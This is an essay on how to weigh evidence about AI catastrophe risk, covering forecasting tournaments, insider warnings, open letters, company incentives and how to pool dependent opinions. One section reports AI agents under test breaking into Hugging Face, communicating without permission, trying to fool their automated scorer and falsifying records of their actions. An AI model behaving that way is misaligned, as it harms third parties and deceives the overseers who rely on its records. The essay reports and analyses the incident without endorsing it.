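Robins trusted superforecasters because of their record, so it matters whether people who forecast well over a few years also tend to have particular views about 2100. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero, none statistically significant, between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

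The results so far don't show whose estimates for 2100 to trust, so they don't support the worried experts either. The correlations are based on 38 questions, few of them about AI, and on participants who were mostly already good at forecasting, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

One other result does seem to favour low estimates. The outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late to reward anyone, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure gave a median risk of extinction from AI of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all 88, and the five experts in the top fifth gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all 29. If people who predict others well are also better at predicting events, the low estimates deserve more trust. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were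 better at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. A high score could therefore reflect shared opinions instead of good judgement.

The surprises about AI progress have not made superforecasters much more worried. In 2022 they gave a 0.73% chance that by 2050 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and Robins cites a 2026 figure of 0.88%. This may be because, as the 2023 study found, progress in many AI capabilities did little to change either side's estimate, while the sceptics said they would take notice of real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

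No study appears to have measured how strongly people's errors about AI catastrophe are correlated, since the outcome has not been observed. The nearest substitute is the correlation between their errors on benchmarks and hydrogen prices, and nobody knows whether it carries over to catastrophe. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, both groups will have underestimated AI again.

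## What do insiders' warnings, silence and incentives show?

Employees of AI companies work with models that nobody outside has used, so they may have evidence that forecasters and academics lack. But few of them publish a probability of catastrophe, so everyone else has to guess what the risk is from whether they carry on working, keep quiet, give a warning, resign or sign a letter.

Each act needs its own likelihood ratio, which compares the act's probability in a high-risk world with its probability in a low-risk one. As in the made-up network, "high risk" means that current methods can't keep very capable systems under control.

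### Would developers stop if they expected to die?

Robins's 2025 factor of 0.6 relied on the argument that developers know the technology best and would stop if they expected it to kill them. That factor is right if developers would certainly continue in a low-risk world, but would have a 40% chance of noticing the danger and stopping in a high-risk one. The usual reply is that developers who notice the danger may not stop. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said people inside the labs see the hazards clearly and continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they don't, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down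 together, but a lab that slows down alone loses. If three quarters of the developers who notice the danger continue for this reason, the chance of continuing in a high-risk world rises from 60% to 90%, and the factor rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

Other developers may accept the risk because they think the benefits are worth it. Like race pressure, this affects only those who have noticed the danger, so it can change the decisions of only the 10% who would still have stopped despite race pressure. Optimism about their own work, by contrast, stops developers from noticing the danger. If 80% of developers would miss the danger instead of 60%, and race pressure keeps three quarters of the others going, 95% continue and the ratio is 0.95. On Robins's first baseline of 30.63%, a ratio of 0.6 gives 21%, while 0.95 gives 29.5%.

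Some people keep working at AI companies despite believing that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of dying doesn't *expect* to die. Developers' continued work is decent evidence that most of them don't consider doom nearly certain. It is much weaker evidence of whether they put the chance at 1% or at 20%, a range that includes many of the survey medians.

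Continued work could even have a likelihood ratio above 1 if racing makes the technology more dangerous. Coxon thinks companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. If so, development at full speed is a reason to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, whatever the developers believe.

Stopping would be much stronger evidence than continuing. If companies had a 5% chance of stopping in a high-risk world and a 1% chance in a low-risk one, stopping would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and continuing a ratio of 0.96. Axios reports that Sam Altman said a security breach in July forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a company might pause to repair its security even if the long-term risk was low, so this pause is weaker evidence of high risk than a stop over fears of extinction would be.

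### How much silence reveals

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Such agreements make employees' silence weaker evidence that the risk is low, as the penalty for warnings did in the network. Robins noted in 2025 that companies make money by playing down risks. The stronger this incentive is, the less weight their apparent calm should get.

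Mild public statements may not be much better evidence than silence. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. That is one person's account of his colleagues. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, supported part of it the same night, writing that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

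### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees' shares only start to vest after six, so he gave his up by leaving, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Someone who wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic would have stayed until November, when Coxon's first shares would have vested.

His sacrifice makes it more likely that he means what he says, but he could also have other motives. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his resignation post has had more than 115 million views, which would appeal to anyone who wants attention.

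But a sincere person can still be wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes the warning, but that belief is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Coxon didn't claim to have discovered anything secret. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what competitive pressure would lead to.

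Some people resign for several reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Someone with several reasons to leave might well have left even if AI risk were low, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

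The number of people who could have resigned also matters. Suppose the leading companies have 25,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of resigning with a public warning if the risk is low, and 3 in 10,000 if it's high. If a particular person chosen in advance resigns this way, the likelihood ratio is 3. But the chance that at least one employee does so in a year is 92% if the risk is low and 99.9% if it's high, so learning only that somebody did has a ratio of just 1.09. Eight such resignations in a year would be strong evidence if the later people weren't following the example of the first, because eight would be normal at the higher rate and rare at the lower one.

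Fortune (2026) notes that dramatic resignations are not uncommon in the industry, but that this case differed because two current employees, Hubinger and Marks, publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. Neither gave up his job to do so. Both were replying to Coxon, and all three worked at Anthropic, so their statements aren't three independent assessments of AI. The statements are better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, because each man could observe his colleagues. They are a good reason to drop a factor that assumed insiders weren't worried, but a much weaker reason to think the insiders are right.

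### Do companies gain by playing the risk up or down?

A warning also means different things depending on whether the speaker's company benefits from it, and people hold opposite views about that.

One view is that companies hide the danger to protect their business. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, took this view of part of the industry in a speech, comparing companies that call the risks fake to tobacco companies that lied about lung cancer. The tabloid site RadarOnline reported the speech in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

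The other view, which Axios attributes to critics of Anthropic and OpenAI, is that the companies exaggerate the danger. On this view, a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which raises the company's valuation, and fear leads to regulation that large established firms can afford and new ones can't.

| What you observe | If companies gain by playing risk down | If companies gain by playing risk up |
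|---|---|---|
| A company warns the public | Strong evidence of danger | Weak evidence |
| A company reassures the public | Weak evidence of safety | Strong evidence of safety |
| How insiders talk in private | More worried than in public | Less worried than in public |
| An employee loses money or a job by warning | Fits well, because the company punishes warnings | Harder to explain |

Anyone who switches between the two views can dismiss every statement a company makes by calling its warnings advertising and its reassurances a cover-up. To avoid this, an estimator has to choose one view before hearing the statement, or give each a probability and average over them, as in the middle column of the earlier incentives table.

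The last two rows suggest how to find out which view is right. Coxon's forfeited shares and his report about private fears fit the first view better. Axios adds that its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly scared, but people talking to a reporter know that what they say may be published. Internal messages that nobody expected to become public would be a better test. Marks's remark about seniority doesn't help much, because senior employees see more of the evidence but also tend to own more shares.

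The same company might exaggerate the power of its future systems and play down a security failure in its current ones. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, a description that might appeal to investors. But OpenAI also admitted that it had been unaware of the attack for a week, which is much harder to read as advertising.

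### One letter with 1,324 signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that says there is a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatures in early August.

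The formula for equally good sources treats 1,324 people with a correlation of 0.3 as equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the formula also fits signatures poorly. It is meant for people who each report how far their evidence moves them, in either direction. A signature shows only that someone agreed to a text somebody else wrote, and a list of signatures leaves out the people who would have refused.

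The letter's wording also made it easy for people with different worries to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter and calls its wording on risk "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Nate Soares, who wanted a blunter text, complained that "address emerging risks" could refer to the security failures of current models or to AI replacing humanity.

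Some signatories left comments that show how much their views differ. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a 28 July copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 70 comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks the most likely outcomes are good. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google believes that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out. If people whose views differ as much as Hadfield's and Clyde's both sign, one signature can't have a likelihood ratio far from 1.

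Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many signatures produces an absurd total even if each ratio is barely above 1. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who found 1,095 signatories among 26,259 people listed on LinkedIn as employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or DeepMind, or 4.17%. Suppose 4.4% of employees would sign if the risk is high and 4% if it's low. Each signature then has a ratio of 1.1, and multiplying 1,095 of them gives about 2 × 10^45. But each of the 25,164 people who didn't sign has a ratio of 0.996, and together they divide the odds by about 4 × 10^45. Counting everybody, the letter halves the odds of high risk, because 4.17% is slightly closer to the 4% expected if risk is low than to the 4.4% expected if it's high.

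The result depends on fractions of a percentage point, and nobody could have said in advance what share to expect. It also depends on the assumption that people decided independently, although many who didn't sign may not have heard of the letter in time. The number of signers is therefore poor evidence. Their identities are more informative, because they include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2025 were assumed not to be worried.

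Many employees risked little by signing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Employees who knew that their boss approved may even have risked a little by refusing. The share who signed was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, which may reflect how worried employees are or how welcome the letter was at each company. About a quarter of the signatures on the 28 July copy are anonymous, so some people apparently still saw a risk in signing.

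Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a bigger risk by signing a different letter. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, it urged limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Signing a letter that opposes an employer's plans is better evidence of what the signatory believes, but this letter was about military use, so it is little evidence about extinction risk.

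The endorsements are evidence of what the companies' leaders want, but incentives could again explain them. Leaders would support tools for slowing everyone down if they feared losing control of AI, but also if they hoped for rules that held back their rivals.

It isn't clear that the letter should raise anyone's P(doom). The letter is evidence that the technology is dangerous, but it also makes people more likely to do something about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster to whom Clarke's respondents often deferred, became more optimistic in response about how the world will handle AI, and Mowshowitz also became more hopeful. The letter can therefore have a likelihood ratio above 1 for "AI is hard to control" and below 1 for "AI will cause a catastrophe".

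### One attack and several reports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so the next day. Hugging Face later released a post-mortem, OpenAI staff gave a conference talk, two long reports came out on 26 August, and the press covered the attack widely.

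All of this describes one attack. Once the victim and the company responsible had both confirmed it, further reports hardly changed the probability that it had happened, though they could still add details that made it look more or less worrying.

| Source | What it could observe for itself | What it shared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Traces of the attack in its own systems | Little |
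| OpenAI | Who was responsible, what happened in training, when staff noticed | Used METR and Redwood's findings in its analysis |
| METR and Redwood Research | The agents' motives and how many took part | Relied on records from OpenAI |
| Press and commentators | Gaps in the reports | Nearly everything else |

Hugging Face's account is the most independent of these. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes it as more technical than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems.

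Only OpenAI could see its training records. It reported that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and to communicate without permission became more common while it was training a model that drove the attack. This may be the most worrying finding, since it suggests that training encouraged the behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it. OpenAI also revealed that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was.

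Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a single report published by two organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, of which about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas the press had mostly described them as trying to steal the answers to a test. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, their stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people, which is somewhat less alarming than a plot against the staff would be.

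These findings are new, but they aren't independent of OpenAI. The three investigators spent six days at its offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a large set of messages that it provided. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove any information that wasn't public, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

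The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Any agreement between the two August reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Wijk and his colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report, and their task didn't include checking its claims.

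Most later commentary adds opinions about the same evidence. One of the investigators published a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It is informative that the attack surprised someone who studies these systems, but the post is not a second report of the attack. By reading critically, Forlini did find that OpenAI hadn't published the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents, and OpenAI didn't respond when she asked about it. Clarke's respondents deferred to Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, more than to anyone but themselves. Her reading of the attack could therefore influence other people's estimates through both the report and her own forecasts.

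The attack also influenced the other signals. Employees published their letter a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility, and Coxon said that the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. A statement by the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) cites both the incidents and the letter. If a forecaster applies a full likelihood ratio to the attack, the letter, the resignation and the congressman's statement, the attack is counted up to four times. To avoid this, the forecaster has to estimate the ratio for each later signal given that everyone involved already knew about the attack.

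## Do expert opinions still count after you have weighed the arguments?

Robins weighed the arguments for doom himself, then adjusted for what superforecasters thought of the same arguments. If their opinion added nothing to his own reading, he should have left it out, and his 2025 estimate would have been 16.6% instead of the corrected 3.8%. His estimate therefore depends heavily on whether someone who has weighed the arguments can still learn from the people who accept or reject them.

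### How an argument can replace an expert

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, argued that an expert's authority adds very little once you have weighed the arguments. He imagines a man who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and an equally surprising one from a teenage delinquent. Neither gives reasons, so the man assigns the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the teenager's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's claim keeps at most a minor advantage.

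Arguments still count after you know people's credentials. Suppose two people make claims about physics, one with a detailed argument and the other with several leaps of faith, and each says that theirs is the best case anyone could make. If you then learn that they have the same credentials, the first claim is still far more plausible.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a causal chain:

truth → arguments → expert belief

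True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts who see those arguments tend to be persuaded. When we know only what an expert believes, we infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. Someone who has the arguments doesn't need the first inference. The arguments screen off the expert's belief, just as knowing that a patient has flu screens off one symptom from another:

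P(claim | arguments, expert belief) = P(claim | arguments)

Yudkowsky later added two more influences on what experts believe:

truth → arguments → expert belief ← noise, bias

Bias is the bad influence on an expert's belief that we can predict, such as a salary that depends on optimism, and noise is the bad influence we can't. Both make the belief weaker evidence for people who haven't seen the arguments, but they don't matter to people who have, because for them the belief was already redundant. If this diagram were complete, anyone who had mastered the arguments about AI risk could ignore the incentives of AI companies when estimating the danger.

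Yudkowsky called the diagram a first-order approximation, mainly of what people *should* pay attention to. It applies only if Arthur understands the technical arguments and the speakers have given all their reasons. Even then, Yudkowsky accepts that authority keeps a little weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and because judging one step of an argument may take thirty years of experience. He says you should trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it comes from him.

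### What if you misjudge the arguments?

The middle variable in Yudkowsky's chain is the actual strength of the arguments, but a reader knows only how strong they seem to her. Her impression and the expert's opinion are both fallible judgments of that strength, so the expert's opinion can still be evidence of whether she judged the arguments correctly.

We can illustrate how much an expert's opinion still counts with the made-up network from earlier, in which AI is dangerous with probability 30% and an expert reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. We add a reader who has studied the evidence and finds it alarming, and assume that her mistakes are independent of the expert's.

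| How often the reader judges the evidence correctly | Her estimate alone | If the expert disagrees | If the expert agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no skill) | 30% | 21% | 41% |
| 65% | 35% | 24% | 45% |
| 80% | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| 95% | 48% | 42% | 49% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the perfect reader in the last row can ignore the expert. Even a reader who is right 95% of the time should lower their estimate from 48% to 42% when the expert disagrees.

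The overlap also affects agreement and disagreement differently. For a reader with no skill, an alarmed expert multiplies the odds by 1.63 and an unalarmed one by 0.61. For an alarmed reader who is right 65% of the time, an expert who agrees multiplies the odds by only 1.48, because the reader has already partly counted that opinion. An expert who disagrees multiplies them by 0.59, a slightly larger effect than for the reader with no skill. In this model, a reader who is no better than the expert has no reason to discount disagreement just because they studied the same evidence.

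This matters for Robins because the superforecasters disagreed with him. The 16.6% would be right only if he read the arguments almost perfectly. If he reads them no better than a superforecaster does, the overlap with his own reading doesn't justify ignoring their number. This reasoning doesn't show that his factor of 0.2 was correct. It also assumes that he and the superforecasters make separate mistakes, but a reader who learned how to think about AI risk from one side's essays may share that side's errors.

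In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) similarly treat the case of two meteorologists who have the same data. Each knows that the data, read correctly, support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% sure of her own reading. They read the data differently, so one says 55% and the other 45%. When they compare notes, both should move to 50%, because the two readings are equally likely to be correct. If both had said 55%, they should become 90% sure that 60% is the correct reading, and so put the chance of rain at 58%. Further agreement could move them closer to 60% but never past it, because agreement doesn't make the data any stronger.

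Other people's opinions can count for more when the shared evidence settles the question. Two friends splitting a restaurant bill both know the total, the tip and the number of people, but one works out $43 each and the other $45. Easwaran and colleagues point out that the friends' arithmetic errors are independent and that the right calculation gives certainty, so each answer counts as much as independent evidence would. AI risk is more like the weather, because even a perfect reading of everything published so far might leave the probability of catastrophe far from both 0% and 100%.

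### Which conditions fail for a lay reader?

Some arguments in the AI debate meet Yudkowsky's conditions. Anyone can check that Bayes factors multiply odds, not probabilities, and a professor who insisted otherwise would be wrong. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "algebra trumps authority", but most of the debate can't be settled by algebra.

One condition for setting aside an expert's opinion after weighing the arguments is that the reader knows all of the expert's reasons. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin objected that this is rare outside a few technical areas, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. The condition is far from met for AI company insiders, because some of their evidence is confidential. A person who has read every public argument about AI risk still hasn't seen that evidence, so she can learn something new from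 an insider's opinion.

Superforecasters mostly have the same evidence about AI as everyone else, but they may be better at judging it. Whether their opinions should still count therefore depends on whether the reader has assessed the arguments correctly. The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues gives reason to doubt that readers have done so, because the two sides could summarise each other's views well and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. At least one side must have badly misjudged arguments that it could explain accurately. A lay reader who has spent a weekend on the subject can't assume that understanding an argument means knowing how much weight to give it.

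Yudkowsky replied to Robin that people tend to give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments. In 2024 another commenter argued that in current politics people give it too little. Popular cranks, the commenter said, persuade audiences who wrongly believe that they can follow the technical details. A partial check may also miss the one flaw that invalidates an argument. Both commenters could be right about different people. But a lay reader can't treat the experts' disagreement with her as worthless, since it is one of the few signs she will get that she has misjudged something.

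### Two numbers instead of one

If people give some weight to each other's opinions, each person's estimate will partly reflect everyone else's, which creates a new way to count the same opinion more than once. To prevent this, some people who forecast AI report two numbers. The inside view is based on their own assessment of the arguments, and the all-things-considered estimate also takes other people's opinions into account. Robins published both numbers in 2026.

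The second number is the one to act on, but the first is more useful to other forecasters. For example, Robins's final 17.42% already gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight. Someone who averages that figure equally with the superforecasters' 0.88% gets 9.1% and unintentionally gives them 80% of the weight.

In a group, the same mistake can compound. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all start at 50% on some claim. Each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so each has an inside view of 60%. They first share these numbers and correctly multiply the three ratios to get 3.4, which raises the probability to 77%.

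A month later they ask each other again. If they report inside views, everyone hears 60% again and nothing changes. If they report only all-things-considered estimates, everyone hears 77% from the other two. Anyone who treats this as new evidence multiplies three odds of 3.4 to 1 together and arrives at 97%. Another round takes them to 99.998%. Each person's two well-informed friends really have become more confident, but nobody has learned anything about the claim since the first meeting.

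Few people multiply so recklessly. Averaging doesn't produce such extreme estimates, but it can still give one person too much influence. Suppose Ann's inside view is 40%, while Ben's and Cara's are both 10%. The average of the three is 20%. But suppose Ben first moves halfway to Ann's view and reports only the result, 25%. Cara then averages 40%, 25% and her own 10%, and gets 25%. Ann's opinion now has half the weight in Cara's estimate instead of a third.

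Easwaran and colleagues work through a case in which only two of three people have conferred. One person is at 80%. The other two were each at 60%, but they have combined their evidence and now both say 69%. If the first person multiplies both reports into her odds, she ends up at 95%. The right answer is 90%, because the two reports contain the same two pieces of evidence. She can get it by giving each report half weight, but she has to know that the other two conferred.

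The blog post *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes the same error among people who state their beliefs in turn. Each person receives one new piece of evidence and hears the beliefs of everyone before them. The third person treats the first two beliefs as independent, although the second already includes the first person's evidence. In the post's simulations of ten people, the group becomes too confident and takes longer to recover from a run of misleading evidence at the start.

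The post's formula counts the first of ten pieces of evidence ten times and the last one once. This understates the overcounting if everybody makes the mistake, because each person then passes on a belief that is already inflated. By the tenth person, the first piece counts 256 times, and the counts for all ten pieces add up to 512. From the second person onwards, the first person's evidence makes up half of the total, no matter how many people join in. If the first people to write about AI risk had a similar advantage, their arguments would be influential partly because they came first.

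Reporting two numbers only partly solves the problem, because people who have talked about AI risk with the same colleagues for years can't easily subtract those conversations from their own judgement. An honest "inside view" may still contain a lot of borrowed opinion. It also helps to say whom you deferred to, as Clarke urged in 2022. Someone who knows that Ben reached 25% by averaging his own estimate with Ann's can undo the averaging, which they couldn't do from the 25% alone.

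### Does a dependent opinion count at all?

Philosophers have also debated this problem outside the context of AI. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) introduces it with a student who cheats in a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Beth and Chad give the same answer, and Anna gives a different one. Going with the majority seems sensible until the student remembers that Chad copied from Beth.

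Most philosophers would say that Chad's answer no longer counts. Thomas Kelly wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Adam Elga, who opposes Kelly in the wider debate about how far to give way when others disagree, considered this point completely uncontroversial.

Alvin Goldman gave a Bayesian argument that a follower's agreement with a guru counts as further evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong. If followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement is certain in both cases and adds nothing. A follower who agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong also adds nothing.

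Jennifer Lackey rejected the general rule because people can depend on someone else and still use their own judgement. If Chad checked Beth's solution before copying it, their shared answer is more likely to be right than Anna's unchecked one. If he instead looked into how reliable Beth is, an outsider has more reason to trust her. Lackey agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he copied Beth blindly, but she thinks we don't need a rule about dependence to explain why. Someone who would copy any answer, however absurd, isn't forming beliefs rationally, so he isn't Beth's equal.

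Barnett accepts most of what Lackey says about these cases but defends the rule with another case. One person judges the sex of a chicken by how it moves its head, and says it's female. Millions of others judge by its strut, and say it's male. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Nobody has copied anyone else, and everyone is equally rational, yet the chicken is still equally likely to be male or female. The millions count as one opinion because they were bound to agree.

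He therefore proposes asking whether we could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If we could have been certain of it in advance, it adds nothing. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copies her blindly, their shared answer is 83% likely to be right. If he checks her work, catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, we can't be sure beforehand that they'll agree, and when they do, their answer is 91% likely to be right. If he solves a yes-or-no problem by himself, is as accurate as Beth and reaches the same answer, the probability is 96%.

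Barnett notes that an opinion can add no evidence even when it isn't fully predictable. Suppose Chad repeats Beth's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six. Goldman's comparison handles this case directly, since Chad is just as likely to agree with Beth when she's wrong as when she's right.

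Another of Barnett's examples shows why a very accurate forecaster can still be redundant. Dawn looks at the answers of three friends who worked separately and goes with the majority. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but someone who has already seen all three answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, an excellent all-things-considered estimate tells you nothing new if you have already counted everything that went into it.

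Both sides of this dispute end up asking whether Chad would have noticed if Beth had been wrong, and that question is the useful part for AI risk. Lackey is right that dependence alone doesn't make an opinion worthless. Someone who became worried after reading Karnofsky's essays depends on Karnofsky, but their agreement still counts if they would have rejected a bad argument. However, a survey can't distinguish people who would have caught the error from people who wouldn't, because both give the same answer.

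Easwaran and colleagues start from the opposite case, where everyone has separate evidence. Under their rule, Upco, you multiply your odds by the other person's. If two people watch a race separately and each is 80% sure that the same horse won, they should both move to 94%. Averaging would leave them at 80%, even though each has just heard from a second witness. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions are about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours, and lay people can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts.

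Simply multiplying the odds would badly mislead Robins. Combining his 30.63% with the superforecasters' 0.12% this way gives about 0.05%, less than half the lower estimate. The method treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so it counts his own 30.63% as evidence against doom. It also assumes that the superforecasters' evidence is independent of his.

Easwaran and colleagues present the rule as a shortcut and say it doesn't fit every case. They allow a different starting point when people share background knowledge, and lower weights when their opinions overlap, as with the two people who had conferred. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general.

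## How can opinions be combined when their overlap is unknown?

No formula can determine the overlap from the opinions alone. Bara proves this with the earlier example of two matching reports, each 70% reliable. Together they justify a probability of 70% if one is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent.

A rule that receives only the reports and their reliability gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The correct answers are 14.5 points apart, so the rule must be wrong by at least 7.2 points in one of the cases. Picking an answer at random doesn't reduce the expected error.

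With two reports, the unavoidable error is at most 7.5 points, however reliable the reports are. It grows with the number of reports. Ten matching reports justify a probability of 70% if nine are copies and 99.98% if all are independent, so any rule that can't distinguish these cases is off by at least 15 points in one of them.

Bara's theorem shows that no rule is right in both cases, but you can still estimate how likely each case is. Suppose you know that half of all second reports are copies. Two matching "yes" reports should then give you a probability of 75%. This is a little below the midpoint between 70%, the answer if the second report is a copy, and 84.5%, the answer if it is independent. Copies always match, while independent reports match only 58% of the time, so a match raises the chance that the second report is a copy from 50% to 63%.

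But the figure of one half has to come from outside the reports. Similar wording can be informative, as Bara accepts, but people who copy can rephrase, and people who saw the same thing can describe it in the same words.

### Treating an opinion as evidence

Robins ran into this problem in 2026. He wrote that he couldn't assign a Bayes factor to the superforecasters' estimate because Bayes' theorem is "underspecified" in such cases. He was half right, because the theorem applies to any fact, including that somebody stated a number, but it doesn't supply the likelihood ratio.

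In the 1970s and 1980s, Peter Morris, Dennis Lindley and Simon French developed an approach that treats an expert as a measuring instrument and the expert's stated probability as its reading. The analyst then judges how probable that reading would be if the claim were true, and if it were false.

For Robins, this means asking how often superforecasters would put the risk below 1% in a world heading for catastrophe, and how often in one that isn't. Suppose they would do so 90% of the time in the safe world. How much their forecast should change the risk estimate then depends on how often they would do so in the doomed world.

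| Chance of an answer below 1% in the doomed world | Likelihood ratio | 42.22% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.94 | 41% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 26% | 0.29 | 17.4% |
| 6.3% | 0.07 | 4.9% |

To reach his published answer of 17.42% on these assumptions, Robins would need to believe that if a catastrophe were really coming, superforecasters would give it at least a 1% chance about three times in four. People can debate that belief. The superforecasters gave probabilities between 2% and 20% to the four AI results that surprised them, so they do sometimes give low probabilities to things that then happen. But none of those probabilities was below 1%, and all four results probably reflect the same surprise.

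This approach is demanding because Robins's likelihoods should take his own reading of the arguments as given, since the superforecasters judged the same arguments, and should also reflect the superforecasters' starting probability. For a calibrated forecaster, the likelihood ratio is the stated odds divided by the starting odds. If the superforecasters started at 1%, their 0.88% has a ratio of 0.88 and is very weak evidence. If they started at 10%, the ratio is 0.08. With several experts, you need the joint probability of their answers in each world, which again depends on the unknown correlation.

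### Two ways to average

Most people skip the likelihoods and average the opinions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Robins got 17.4% this way, with 60% of the weight on 0.88% and 40% on 42.22%.

Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no claim, this is the same as taking the weighted average of the log-odds. Measured in doublings of the odds, 0.88% is −6.82 and 42.22% is −0.45, so the weighted average is −4.27, which is a probability of 4.9%.

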